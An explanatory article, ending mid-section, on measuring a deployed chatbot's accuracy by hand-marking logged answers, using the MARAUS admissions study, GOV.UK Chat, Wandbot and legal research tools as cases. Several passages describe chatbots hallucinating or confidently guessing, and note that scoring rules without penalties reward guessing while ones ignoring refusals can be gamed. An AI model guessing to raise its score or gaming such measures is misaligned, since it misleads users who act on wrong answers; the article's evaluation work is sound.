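# Measuring the accuracy of a deployed AI chatbot by checking its answers by hand

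## How a deployed chatbot's answers are checked by hand

A question-answering chatbot is a program that writes replies to questions asked in ordinary language. Most now run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce fluent writing. A chatbot is deployed once the public can ask it questions. The British government runs GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions about subjects such as tax, benefits and visas, and some universities use chatbots to answer applicants.

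The most direct way to measure how often a deployed chatbot is right is to have people read the replies that real users received and mark each one correct or wrong. The result is usually a single percentage, the chatbot's accuracy. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports an accuracy of 90%, measured using both subject experts and automated tools. In one earlier pilot, the chatbot's builders scored 1,084 questions and answers by hand.

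### How the chatbot arrives at an answer

On its own, an LLM answers from what it learned in training, which may not include this year's entry requirements at a particular university. A common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches the organisation's documents for relevant passages and the LLM writes its answer from them. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) credits the idea to a 2020 paper by Lewis and colleagues.

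*Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) divides the work of these systems into two phases. In the first, before anyone asks a question, software cuts the documents into short passages, or chunks. An embedding model turns each chunk into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, and a database stores the lists. In the second phase, when a question arrives, the same embedding model converts it into numbers, and the database returns the few chunks whose numbers are closest. The software combines those chunks and the question into a prompt, the text the LLM receives, and the LLM writes its answer.

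Their example is a user who asks by what percentage a company's revenue rose from 2023 to 2024. The search returns one chunk that gives revenue of $8 million for 2023, another that gives $10 million for 2024, and an irrelevant third about the location of the company's headquarters. The LLM calculates the increase and answers 25%. If the search had missed the 2024 chunk, the LLM could not have calculated the increase, and Kim and colleagues stress that even a very capable model cannot make up for a missing passage. The search can easily miss a chunk because there are so many. According to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* transparency record, that chatbot draws on roughly 100,000 web pages in about 700,000 chunks. An answer can also be wrong when the right chunks are in the prompt, if the LLM misreads them. Someone who reads only the finished answer can see that it is wrong but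 can't tell which step failed.

### From the log to a percentage

People checking a chatbot's answers by hand work from the log, the stored record of real users' conversations with it. One user message and the reply to it make an answer pair. The Government Digital Service logs GOV.UK Chat's questions, answers and the details of each LLM response, and keeps them for 12 months. It also links each user's exchanges into a conversation history, according to its *GOV.UK Chat* privacy notice. The history helps anyone who reads the log later, because a follow-up like "and for part-time students?" makes no sense without the message before it.

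A chatbot's log may not contain every question users typed. GOV.UK Chat checks each incoming question for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers and, if it finds one, rejects the question before storing it. A later check of stored question-and-answer pairs will therefore not count these failures.

The check itself is simple to describe. Someone takes answer pairs from the log, either all of them or a selection. A rater, meaning a person who marks answers, reads each pair and compares the answer with a reference: an official document, a model answer, or just what the rater happens to know. The rater marks the answer correct or wrong. Then

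accuracy = answers marked correct ÷ answers counted.

If 46 out of 50 answers are correct, accuracy is 92%. The hard part is deciding which answers to include and which of those to count as correct.

An early case shows how much an accuracy score can depend on which questions are counted. LUNAR was a system that answered geologists' questions about the chemistry of the Apollo moon rocks. *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering* (Woods, 1978) reports that it understood and answered 78% of questions correctly in a 1971 demonstration. Another 12% failed because of clerical slips such as dictionary errors, and 10% because of serious failures of interpretation. The geologists could phrase their questions as they liked, but the count covered only questions that the database could answer, and it left out comparisons, which LUNAR could not yet handle. If the geologists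 had asked 20 excluded questions for every 100 that counted, and LUNAR had failed on all of them, including those questions would have lowered its score to 78 out of 120, or 65%.

Large-scale human marking began in 1999, when the US standards institute NIST ran a question-answering track at its Text REtrieval Conference (TREC). Assessors judged 37,927 responses to 198 questions, and the best systems found a correct response to more than two thirds of the questions, according to NIST's *Overview* of the track. A year later, in *How to Evaluate Your Question Answering System Every Day*, Breck, Burger and colleagues pointed out that a developer who spends the day marking answers has no time to improve the system. They built a program that compared the key words of each response with a human-written answer key, and it agreed with the TREC assessors 93% to 95% of the time.

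Breck and colleagues used "every day" to mean rerunning the same questions after each change to the software, whereas a deployed chatbot gets new questions each day, for which nobody has written an answer key. Even when a question is familiar, the old marks are hard to reuse. A search engine returns documents with identifiers, so a verdict on a document still holds when another system finds it. Answers have no identifiers, which is why Voorhees and Tice (2000), in *Building a Question Answering Test Collection*, considered a reusable collection for question answering fundamentally harder to create.

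### Why a benchmark score does not settle the matter

A benchmark is a test whose questions, and whose answers or marking scheme, are set in advance. Every system faces the same items, so a benchmark is good for comparing systems, or two versions of one system. The items can come from real users. WildBench, for instance, consists of 1,024 tasks taken from over a million chat logs (*K-Bench*, 2026). But the tasks then stay the same, even if users start asking different things. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) describes automated tests against prepared answers and expert reading of conversation logs as separate pillars of evaluation.

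A benchmark score may not carry over to a deployed chatbot, partly because the system tested often differs slightly from the one people use. Researchers usually test a model through its API, the interface for programmers, while the public uses a product that adds hidden instructions and other software. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions both ways to seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families. Across nine benchmarks, the chat interfaces scored 3.4 percentage points lower on average. The ranking of the systems sometimes changed too. On one benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Claude Haiku 4.5 by 92.4% to 87.3% through the API but lost by 88.3% to 89.0% in the chat interface. Wang and colleagues could not confirm that each company served exactly the same model both ways, so a difference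 between models may explain part of the gap. That hardly matters to users, because the API score still measures something other than the product they use. An admissions chatbot also adds its own document search, so expecting a smaller gap there would be optimistic.

The other reason is that users don't ask questions the way a benchmark does. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) gave people benchmark questions to answer by chatting with an LLM, then compared their accuracy with the model's own on the same 396 questions. When the model had to reply with a single letter, as many benchmarks require, its accuracy differed from the users' by 21 percentage points on average. When it could reply freely, the difference was still 10 points. People rephrased the questions and left out information, and they sometimes caught the model's mistakes. The two models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b, are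 now old, and the study scored people's final answers rather than the chatbot's replies. Missing information should still matter in admissions, because an applicant may ask whether 25 points is enough without naming the degree, whereas a benchmark question includes everything needed to answer it.

### The MARAUS study

The University of Transport Technology in Hanoi handles more than 10,000 enquiries a year from applicants. In the busiest weeks, fewer than ten admission officers answer them by phone, email, Facebook Messenger and other channels. Some questions come in hundreds of times in one day, while others take more work to answer. Vietnamese applicants can earn bonus points for the region they live in and for belonging to a priority group, so an officer has to combine several rules to answer even "how many points do I have?"

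Nguyen-Duc, Vu Manh and colleagues (2025) describe their admissions chatbot, MARAUS (Multi-Agent and Retrieval-Augmented University Admission System), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent RAG for Real-World University Admissions Counseling*. A coordinating program sends each question down one of four routes, which look up information, calculate scores, predict which programmes an applicant could get into, or handle questions the program cannot classify with confidence. The document search matches passages by both meaning and keyword. An LLM then rates the candidate passages, and the two best go into the prompt. If the answer does not cite a passage, the software discards it and generates another.

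Before launch, the team tried several designs on 100 questions for which the university had supplied the right answers. The design they chose reached a precision of 0.985 and a recall of 0.89, compared with 0.70 and 0.65 for an LLM with no document search. The paper's 1.45% hallucination rate also comes from this stage. This test was a benchmark in the sense above, and it does not directly measure how MARAUS did with the public.

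The public used the chatbot for two weeks in the summer of 2025. Their questions ranged from simple look-ups, such as whether the university offers medical programmes, to which major would suit an introvert. The paper's co-authors then inspected 6,079 answer pairs by hand. They counted an answer as correct if it gave "neither incorrect information nor irrelevant responses", and divided the number of correct answers by the total number of questions.

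Accuracy averaged 92% and ranged from 87% to 94% on individual days. The number of questions per day ranged from 180 on 5 July to 797 on 24 June. "7 admission officers and test users" also rated the service as a whole, rather than single answers, and gave it an average of 4.5 out of 5.

This is a lot of material for such a study. *Marcel* (2025) covers another university's admissions chatbot, which exchanged 358 messages with 27 users in its own two-week run. The MARAUS check also seems to have covered the whole log. An average exchange used about 1,808 tokens, the fragments of text in which LLM providers measure usage, so days with 180 and 797 questions should have used about 325,000 and 1.44 million tokens. Nguyen-Duc and colleagues report daily totals from 350,000 to 1.4 million, about what one would expect if the pairs they counted were all the traffic.

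An accuracy of 92% across 6,079 pairs means about 486 wrong answers, or some 35 a day over two weeks. Because 92% is rounded, the number could be anywhere from 456 to 516. This estimate assumes that 92% is the share of all 6,079 pairs, not the plain average of the daily percentages, which can differ. If the chatbot had scored 94% on the 797-question day and 87% on the 180-question day, the average of the two percentages would be 90.5%, but 92.7% of the two days' answers would be correct.

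### What the study leaves open

Nguyen-Duc and colleagues say much more about how many answers they marked than about how they marked them. They mention no written marking guide, only the one-sentence definition of a correct answer. An applicant might give a transcript score, a region and a priority group and ask for the total. A reply that explains the bonus rules accurately but never adds up the points contains no incorrect information and is hardly irrelevant, so the definition seems to allow it to be marked correct, even though the applicant still doesn't have the total.

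They also don't report a second rater, so readers can't tell how many of the verdicts another careful person would have reversed. Reading the log once takes about 100 hours at a minute per pair, so it would be understandable if nobody read it twice.

The MARAUS paper also reports no rater independent of the system's builders. The raters were co-authors of the paper, which presents MARAUS as its authors' own system. An outsider might have found more than 486 errors. Even an unbiased rater can miss a wrong answer, such as a plausible cut-off score taken from last year's table, so some of the answers marked correct may have been wrong.

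Finally, they don't say whether a reply to an unclear question should count as an error or be left out of the calculation. They attribute many of the wrong answers to users' vague or inaccurate wording, so they evidently counted at least some of these against the chatbot. If 200 of the 486 wrong answers were replies to questions that nobody could have understood, leaving those pairs out would raise accuracy from 92% to 95% without any change to the chatbot.

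## What is counted: answers, claims, conversations and refusals

An accuracy figure is a fraction, so its meaning depends on what counts as one item and which items go into the denominator. Nguyen-Duc and colleagues counted answer pairs in the MARAUS log. Counting the facts inside each answer, or whole conversations, would have given a different percentage for the same chatbot.

### One log, three percentages

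A claim is a single statement that is true or false by itself, such as "applications close on 30 June". An answer is everything the chatbot writes in reply to one message, and it may contain a dozen claims or none. A conversation is the full series of messages and replies between one user and the chatbot. Counting claims shows how much of what the chatbot writes is true. Counting answers shows how often a reply is free of mistakes, and counting conversations shows how many users saw no mistakes at all.

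These percentages can differ widely. In an example with invented numbers, five applicants talk to an admissions chatbot, and a rater who knows the rules checks every claim.

| What the applicant asked about | Answers | Claims | Wrong claims | Answers with a wrong claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuition fee | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Choice of programme | 4 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Admission score | 7 | 30 | 2 | 1 |
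| Dormitory | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Scholarships | 6 | 27 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 4 | 3 |

The chatbot got 76 of 80 claims right (95%) and gave 17 faultless answers out of 20 (85%). Two of the five applicants had a faultless conversation (40%). The university could truthfully publish any of these figures as the chatbot's accuracy.

The two wrong claims about the admission score came from one mistake. The chatbot gave the wrong regional bonus and then added it to the total, so a count of claims includes the mistake twice. A count of conversations is harsh in another way, because a conversation with one wrong answer out of seven fails just as one with seven wrong answers does, and longer conversations give the chatbot more chances to fail. A more lenient rule would pass a conversation if the user left with the right information. Under that rule, three of the five conversations would pass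 if the chatbot corrected the bonus two messages later.

Converting one of these percentages into another requires knowing how the errors cluster. The MARAUS log contains roughly 486 wrong answers. If every conversation had three answer pairs, there were about 2,026 conversations, and the wrong answers could have fallen in as few as 162 of them or as many as 486. Between 76% and 92% of conversations would then have been free of errors. Some clustering within conversations seems likely. Nguyen-Duc and colleagues give the example of a user who mentions coming from Quang Tri, a Vietnamese province, and later asks about priority points. If the chatbot loses track of the province, it will probably get every later answer about points wrong.

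### How raters check single claims

Checking claims takes more preparation than checking answers, because someone has to split the text into claims first. In *WikiChat*, Semnani, Yao and colleagues (2023) evaluated a chatbot that answered from Wikipedia. They used GPT-4, then a leading LLM, to break each reply into small claims that made sense alone. For example, a rater can't check "it goes up by 5% next year" unless the claim names the fee and the year. A search program then fetched Wikipedia passages for each claim, and paid online workers decided whether the passages supported the claim, refuted it or contained too little information to tell. When there was too little information, the researchers searched the rest of Wikipedia themselves, in case the program had missed the right page.

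WikiChat's claims were factually accurate 97.3% of the time in conversations with simulated users and 97.9% of the time with real people asking about recent events. If every reply had contained exactly four claims, the 97.3% figure would mean that between 89% and 97% of replies were free of error. The share would be 89% if each wrong claim were in a different reply, and 97% if wrong claims always came four to a reply.

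A count of claims helps the people who repair a chatbot, because it shows which sentence was wrong, but it is a poor guide to what users experience. Long replies count for more than short ones, and padding raises the score. If the invented chatbot above had added one true sentence about the university's history to each of its 20 answers, its score would have risen from 95% to 96%. A reply that is true but irrelevant also scores well. To address this, Semnani and colleagues had GPT-4 score relevance separately, along with other qualities such as whether the reply was informative. When WikiChat found nothing relevant, it gave a version of "Sorry, I'm not sure", which contains no factual claim and so does not affect the percentage.

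### A percentage without a unit

The MARAUS team reported a hallucination rate of 1.45% from a test of 100 questions before launch. (A hallucination is a statement that an LLM has made up.) That rate can't be a share of the 100 answers, because one hallucinated answer would be 1% and two would be 2%. Nguyen-Duc and colleagues must have counted or averaged something else, but they don't name another unit in their description of the test.

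The 1.45% could be a share of claims, since 5 hallucinated claims among 345 would give that rate, and three or four claims per answer is plausible. It could also come from repeated runs, but only if all 100 questions were asked at least 11 times. Eleven runs would produce 1,100 answers, and 16 hallucinated ones would be 1.45%. One hallucinated answer out of 69 would also give that rate, if the team had some reason to leave out the other 31.

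The neighbouring figures don't show whether a recall of 0.89 means 89 of the 100 questions. Precision is the share of what a system returns that is right, and recall is the share of what it should have returned that it did return. If the system got 89 of the 100 questions right, the closest possible values to the paper's precision of 0.985 are 0.989 (89 out of 90) and 0.978 (89 out of 91). The F1 score, a standard average of precision and recall, should be about 0.935, but the paper gives 0.91, although the same calculation matches the reported scores for the two designs that the team rejected. That set of results may therefore also contain a simple error.

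Whatever the unit was, comparing the 1.45% with the 8% of logged answers that the raters marked wrong does not show that most errors in public use were something other than hallucinations.

### The same question asked again

A chatbot may answer the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next, because LLMs usually choose their words partly at random. MARAUS set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to 0.7, so some variation was to be expected. Another possible unit to count is therefore a question asked several times, which gets credit only if every reply is correct.

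*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's score depends on what counts as a success. The benchmark has 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming, grouped into families of four close variants. On a single try, the best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When one success within a family was enough, they reached 100%. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated runs and all the variants, the same five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

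The gap is probably smaller for an admissions chatbot. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a prompt that had already tripped up at least one model, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which hardly matters when applicants type their questions. But for any chatbot, 97% accuracy on single tries could mean either that it always fails on 3% of questions and never on the rest, or that every question has a 3% chance of a wrong reply on each try. In the second case, only about 89% of questions would get four right replies in a row (0.97⁴). A team can fix a question that always fails by correcting a document. Random failures are harder to find, because someone who retests the question will usually get a good answer.

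A log normally holds one answer to each user's question, so a rater can't use it to tell these cases apart directly. Popular questions are a partial exception. If 300 applicants ask about tuition on the same day, their exchanges amount to a repeated test, and a rater can group them to see whether the answers agree.

Grouping answers by question also shows how much popular questions affect an accuracy figure. Suppose a log has 100 answers. Sixty are correct replies to the same tuition question, and the other 40 are replies to 40 different questions, with 8 wrong. The chatbot's accuracy is 92% by answers but 80% by distinct questions (33 out of 41). The 92% is the better estimate of what a typical user gets, while the 80% is a better indication of how much of the subject the chatbot can handle.

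### What to do with "unsure"

Evaluators who count answers still have to decide which answers to include in the denominator. Weights & Biases' *How to Evaluate an LLM, Part 2* reports this choice unusually openly. It describes an early check, run in 2023, of the software company's support chatbot, Wandbot, which answered developers' questions from the company's documentation. The company collected 132 questions from real users, had Wandbot answer them again, and gave the replies to its own machine-learning engineers. Five engineers read 20 replies each, and the article's author read the remaining 32.

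The company booked a three-hour call for the engineers to work together. They marked each reply correct, incorrect or unsure, and their instructions were to mark as few as possible unsure, ideally none. They ran any code in a reply to see if it worked, and marked a reply incorrect if it should have contained code and didn't. They discussed doubtful cases and adjusted the criteria slightly as they went.

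Of the 132 replies, 88 were marked correct, 32 incorrect and 12 unsure. Weights & Biases reported an accuracy of 66.7% (88 out of 132), which treats every unsure reply as wrong. Leaving out the unsure replies gives 73.3% (88 out of 120), and counting them all as correct gives 75.8% (100 out of 132).

Leaving out the unsure replies can distort the result, because they weren't an ordinary cross-section. Some were replies to questions that gave too little information for the engineers to tell whether the reply was useful. Others were too generic, as when a user asks how to use one of the company's tools with another company's software and the reply covers only the tool. So 73.3% is the accuracy on cases clear enough to judge, which are likely to be the easier ones. The 66.7% figure counts unsure replies against the chatbot, including some where the user's question was too vague. Neither figure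 is wrong, and it is sensible to publish all three counts, as Weights & Biases did, so that readers can calculate the accuracy either way.

Without an "unsure" option, raters have to mark even the replies they doubt as correct or incorrect. The Wandbot engineers chose "unsure" for 9% of replies even after they had been told to avoid it, and that share is larger than the error rate in the MARAUS log.

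### Greetings and questions outside the subject

Greetings and thanks also produce answer pairs, and the chatbot almost never gets them wrong. Suppose a log has 1,000 pairs, of which 200 are greetings and thanks, and the chatbot responds correctly to all of these and to 90% of the 800 real questions. Counting everything gives 920 out of 1,000, or 92%, which lowers the apparent error rate by a fifth, from 10% to 8%. Greetings and thanks should be left out of the count because people consult an admissions chatbot to get their questions answered.

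Questions outside the chatbot's subject are harder to deal with, because the chatbot can handle them correctly without answering them. Weights & Biases wanted Wandbot to reply to these with a stock message asking for a question about the company's products. Of the 132 questions, 15 were off the subject, and Wandbot gave the stock reply to 8 of them. The other 7 shared keywords with the documentation, so the search returned passages that looked relevant, and Wandbot often made up an answer from them.

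Leaving off-topic questions out of the count would hide cases where the chatbot answered when it should have declined. Counting them with the rest combines two abilities in one figure, answering from the documentation and recognizing when to decline. For Wandbot, the choice barely changes the result. If the engineers marked the 8 stock replies correct and the other 7 wrong, accuracy on the remaining 117 questions was 68%, against 67% overall. But a chatbot on a public website may get far more off-topic questions than one for software developers, and then it makes sense to report them separately.

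### Refusals

A refusal is a reply in which the chatbot declines to answer or says it doesn't know. Three definitions keep refusals from getting lost in the total:

answer rate = questions answered ÷ all questions

accuracy over answered questions = correct answers ÷ questions answered

accuracy over all questions = correct answers ÷ all questions

If refusals never count as correct, the share of all questions answered correctly is the answer rate multiplied by the accuracy. GOV.UK Chat had an answer rate of 88% and an accuracy of 90%. Assuming the 90% covers only answered questions, the chatbot would answer 880 out of 1,000 questions, getting 792 right and 88 wrong, and refuse the other 120. It would therefore answer 79% of all questions correctly.

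One reason to count a refusal as an error is that the user leaves without an answer. A refused applicant may also phone the admissions office, adding to the work the chatbot was meant to reduce. And a measure that ignores refusals is easy to game. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that a model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. A chatbot that refused everything except the tuition question could score 100% on the questions it answered.

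The argument against counting a refusal as a wrong answer is that the two do different amounts of harm. An applicant who gets no answer about a deadline can ask somebody else, but one who gets the wrong date may miss the deadline. Counting them the same also means that a guess always scores better on average than a refusal. If a chatbot has a 30% chance of getting a question right, a guess earns 0.3 points on average and a refusal earns none, so a team that wants the best score will build a chatbot that guesses. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, made the same complaint about the benchmarks that AI companies use.

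One remedy is to subtract points for each wrong answer. If a correct answer scores 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −*w*, then a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − *w*(1 − *p*) on average. Guessing scores better than refusing only if *p* is greater than *w* ÷ (1 + *w*). The chatbot should therefore answer only when it is more than 50% sure if the penalty is 1 point, or more than 80% sure if the penalty is 4.

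The choice of penalty can decide which of two chatbots scores higher. Suppose the chatbot above, which gives 792 right answers and 88 wrong ones, is compared with a second that answers all 1,000 questions and gets 850 right. With no penalty, the second scores higher, by 850 to 792. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, the first is slightly ahead, by 704 to 700. With a penalty of 4, the first leads by 440 to 250. Setting the penalty takes judgment, because it depends on how much a wrong answer harms an applicant and how easily an applicant who gets no answer can find help elsewhere.

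### Telling guessing from ignorance

Artificial Analysis uses a penalty of 1 in AA-Omniscience, its benchmark of factual knowledge. The model must answer hard questions from memory and is told to answer only if it is confident. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) use another LLM to sort each reply into correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect. They acknowledge that a model that refused every question would score 0 and would have come fourth out of the 36 models they tested.

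Alongside the net score they report a second measure:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

This rate covers only the questions that the model failed to get right, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer to them instead of responding "I don't know". It can be near zero for a model that gets few questions right but responds "I don't know" to the rest, and near 100% for a model that gets most questions right but guesses at the rest.

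According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 questions, each asked once. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives results from October 2026 that show how much the rate can differ from accuracy. The table's last two columns and the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5, which had a net score of 48, are calculated from the published figures. The last column leaves out partially correct answers.

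| Model | Correct, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Incorrect, of all questions | Correct, of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 50% | 17% | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 96% |

Opus 5.5 ranks first on accuracy over all questions but last on accuracy over answered questions. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59%, although only one model was more accurate, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

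This rate is easy to misread because its denominator includes only the questions the model failed to get right. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, so it gave wrong answers to 88% of the remaining 46%, or about 40% of all questions. The article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* explained the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but then the 88% and the 54% accuracy it reported would add up to 142% of the questions. The news site The Decoder correctly took the 88% as a sign of overconfidence rather than ignorance.

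The same calculation works on a chatbot's log if the raters mark refusals separately. The cautious chatbot above didn't answer 208 questions correctly, and 88 of those got a wrong answer, so its hallucination rate is 42%. Unlike the benchmark, whose questions all have known answers, an admissions log contains questions that the chatbot should refuse. If 40 of the 120 refusals were replies to questions about other universities, those refusals were appropriate, and leaving them out raises the accuracy from 79% to 82.5% (792 out of 960).

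It isn't clear how the MARAUS raters treated refusals. A reply such as "I don't have that information, please call the admissions office" is neither incorrect nor irrelevant, so it meets their definition of a correct answer. The chatbot's instructions discouraged speculation, so it probably refused sometimes. If 5% of the 6,079 replies were refusals and the raters marked them all correct, MARAUS answered 87% of the questions correctly, not 92%.

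## What makes an answer wrong

Raters who agree on which answers to count can still report very different accuracies if they define "correct" differently. The MARAUS raters counted an answer as correct if it contained nothing false and nothing irrelevant, so an answer could pass even if it left out a condition the applicant needed. The same answer would fail the stricter rule that the Government Digital Service applies to GOV.UK Chat.

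### Four tests

An answer is true if its statements match the facts, and grounded if the documents given to the chatbot support those statements. It is complete if it includes every condition or exception the user needs in order to act on it, and relevant if it addresses what the user asked.

An answer can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose a university closes applications on 20 July, and applicants who claim priority points must also send a certificate by 10 July. Last year the closing date was 31 July, and the chatbot's documents still include the old notice. The table shows four possible replies to applicants who ask when applications close.

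| Reply | True | Grounded | Complete | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "31 July", from last year's notice | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "20 July", although the search found no passage with a date | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| "20 July", from this year's notice, to an applicant who has mentioned priority points | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "The course lasts four years", from this year's brochure | Yes | Yes | No | No |

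The 31 July reply matches an outdated document, so a rater who checks it only against that document will pass it. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example from tests of AI legal research tools used by American lawyers. Lexis+ AI, from the legal publisher LexisNexis, presented the "undue burden" standard as the current test for abortion laws. It cited a real case that described the standard and that no court had overturned. But the standard came from an older decision, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

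An answer can also be true but have no support in the documents. *Is Our Chatbot Telling Lies?* (Lassche, Overeem and Rastogi, 2024), a study of the support chatbot at the Dutch software company AFAS, gives an example. A user asks what happens when they click the salary button, and the chatbot replies that a salary overview appears. The documentation didn't mention this, and the answer was apparently a guess based on the button's name. This guess does the user no harm, but a similar guess could be wrong if a button's name is misleading. An ungrounded answer is therefore worth recording as a warning sign, even when it is true.

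Magesh and colleagues marked correctness and groundedness separately. They called an answer correct if it was factually right and relevant, even if it covered only part of the question. They then called a correct answer grounded if it cited legal documents that supported its main points, misgrounded if it cited documents that didn't, and ungrounded if it cited nothing. Only correct and grounded answers counted as accurate. False or misgrounded answers counted as hallucinations, and refusals and ungrounded answers counted as incomplete. They were also stricter about grounding than computer scientists usually are, because a passage the search returned did not count as support if it came from the wrong jurisdiction.

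The treatment of incomplete answers greatly affects the scores. On 202 questions, Lexis+ AI was accurate 65% of the time and a rival, Ask Practical Law AI, about 20%. Another 18% of Lexis+ AI's answers and 62% of Ask Practical Law AI's were incomplete. If only false statements and false citations had counted as wrong, the two would have scored 83% and 82%. A lawyer who needs a usable answer with an authority to cite would find the 65% and 20% figures far more informative. The researchers tested the tools in spring 2024, so the figures are of historical interest only.

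### The reference decides the verdict

An answer can pass against one reference and fail against another. If the reference is last year's notice, "31 July" counts as correct. If the reference is a model answer containing only "20 July", the reply that omits the certificate also counts as correct, and only a rater who knows the admission rules will notice the omission.

At AFAS, support staff rated the truthfulness of the chatbot's answers from one to five stars. Some true answers got three stars or fewer because the staff knew a better solution that wasn't in the documents given to the chatbot. The answers had no fault when judged by those documents. Lassche and colleagues advise companies to be clear about whether they are evaluating the chatbot or its documentation.

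To measure the accuracy of what the public receives, raters should check answers against the facts, as far as they can establish them. An applicant who is given the wrong deadline may miss the real one whether the chatbot misread a document or the document was out of date. The people who repair the chatbot need to know which of these happened, so raters should also compare the answer with the passages that the search retrieved. In early tests of GOV.UK Chat, experts assessed both the responses and the retrieved pages, according to the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024).

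The facts also have to be those of the right day. Broome (2026), in *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT*, quotes a British government blog about a Google search for the cost of setting up a charity. Google's AI summary gave £40 by post or £13 online. The blog compares this with the fee for incorporating a company, which since 1 February 2026 has been £124 by post or £100 online. A rater who reads a January answer about that fee in March has to use the old fee. (The example also shows how slippery a reference can be, since not every charity is a company.)

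For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC had journalists rate AI assistants' answers about the news. Each answer carried the date on which the assistant gave it, and the journalists judged it by the facts as of that date. An assistant was therefore not marked down for missing later developments, but it was marked down for information that was already out of date. For example, the German broadcaster DW reports that one answer named Jens Stoltenberg as NATO's secretary general after Mark Rutte had taken over.

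To follow this rule, a university has to keep dated copies of its documents as well as a dated log. Suppose it announces on 18 July that the closing date has moved from 20 to 27 July. The answer "20 July" is right on 17 July and wrong on 19 July, but a rater who checks the log in August against only the final notice will mark it wrong on both days.

### What "accurate" means for GOV.UK Chat

The Government Digital Service developed GOV.UK Chat with six quality criteria:

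- groundedness, meaning that responses strictly follow the GOV.UK content that the search retrieved
- relevance and answer rate, meaning that responses address the question and deal correctly with questions outside the chatbot's scope
- factual accuracy, which requires checking all facts against GOV.UK
- factual completeness, meaning that responses include all necessary details
- reliability, meaning consistent performance and answers
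- reputational safety, which is about limiting the risk of inappropriate or inaccurate text

A rater can't apply all six criteria to a single answer, because reliability only shows over many answers and an answer rate describes a whole set of questions. The other criteria include the four tests above, but with GOV.UK as the reference for the facts. The design pays particular attention to groundedness. According to the chatbot's official record from DSIT, the British technology department, its instructions tell the LLM to ignore what it learned in training.

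For the published figure, the Government Digital Service's assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of content published on GOV.UK. By this measure, accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. The Government Digital Service credits its data scientists and better AI models. That seems plausible, but the agency doesn't say whether both scores came from the same questions, and a change in the questions could account for part of the rise.

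Its staff also reviewed answers given to real users. In a web pilot, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions, and the team scored 419 conversations and 1,084 answer pairs by hand. The pairs amounted to less than 5% of the questions. In a later four-week pilot in the GOV.UK app, 641 people asked 2,670 questions, and the team reviewed the answers to the 1,338 that were within the chatbot's scope, about half of those asked. The Government Digital Service does not say that the 90% figure comes from either sample.

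The Government Digital Service adds that an "inaccurate" answer often deals with some parts of the question but not all. If that were true of half the inaccurate answers, 95% of answers would be at least partly right. Some of these partial answers may be deliberate, because when GOV.UK doesn't contain a complete answer, the chatbot gives a partial one and directs the user to the most relevant guidance. The Government Digital Service considers this better than giving misleading information, and it is surely right. But if assessors mark such a reply inaccurate, a chatbot that says its answer is incomplete scores no better than one that makes up the missing part.

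GOV.UK Chat's 90% is therefore not a worse result than MARAUS's 92%. If one in ten of the answers MARAUS's raters marked correct left out a condition the applicant needed, counting completeness would have lowered MARAUS's score to 83%.

### Three tax questions

These definitions are easier to judge when applied to real answers. In May 2026, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance in Britain, asked GOV.UK Chat a series of common tax questions. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (LITRG, 2026) describes three of the answers in enough detail to mark them.

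One question was whether someone who had received £5,000 in bank interest needed to do a tax return. The chatbot replied that people have to register for a return if their income from savings is over £10,000, and that £5,000 is below this. It added that other circumstances can make a return necessary, encouraged the user to check, and briefly explained how people pay tax without a return. This answer meets the standards for truth, completeness and relevance. The final explanation is important because without it a user could conclude that someone who doesn't need a return owes no tax. A sensible user would check the other circumstances and, if none applied, do nothing.

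LITRG also asked whether capital gains tax would be due if someone gave a house to their sister. The chatbot said it would not. But tax law generally treats a gift as a sale at market value. If the owner paid £150,000 for the house and it is worth £250,000 on the day of the gift, the owner has made a gain of £100,000 and may owe tax on it.

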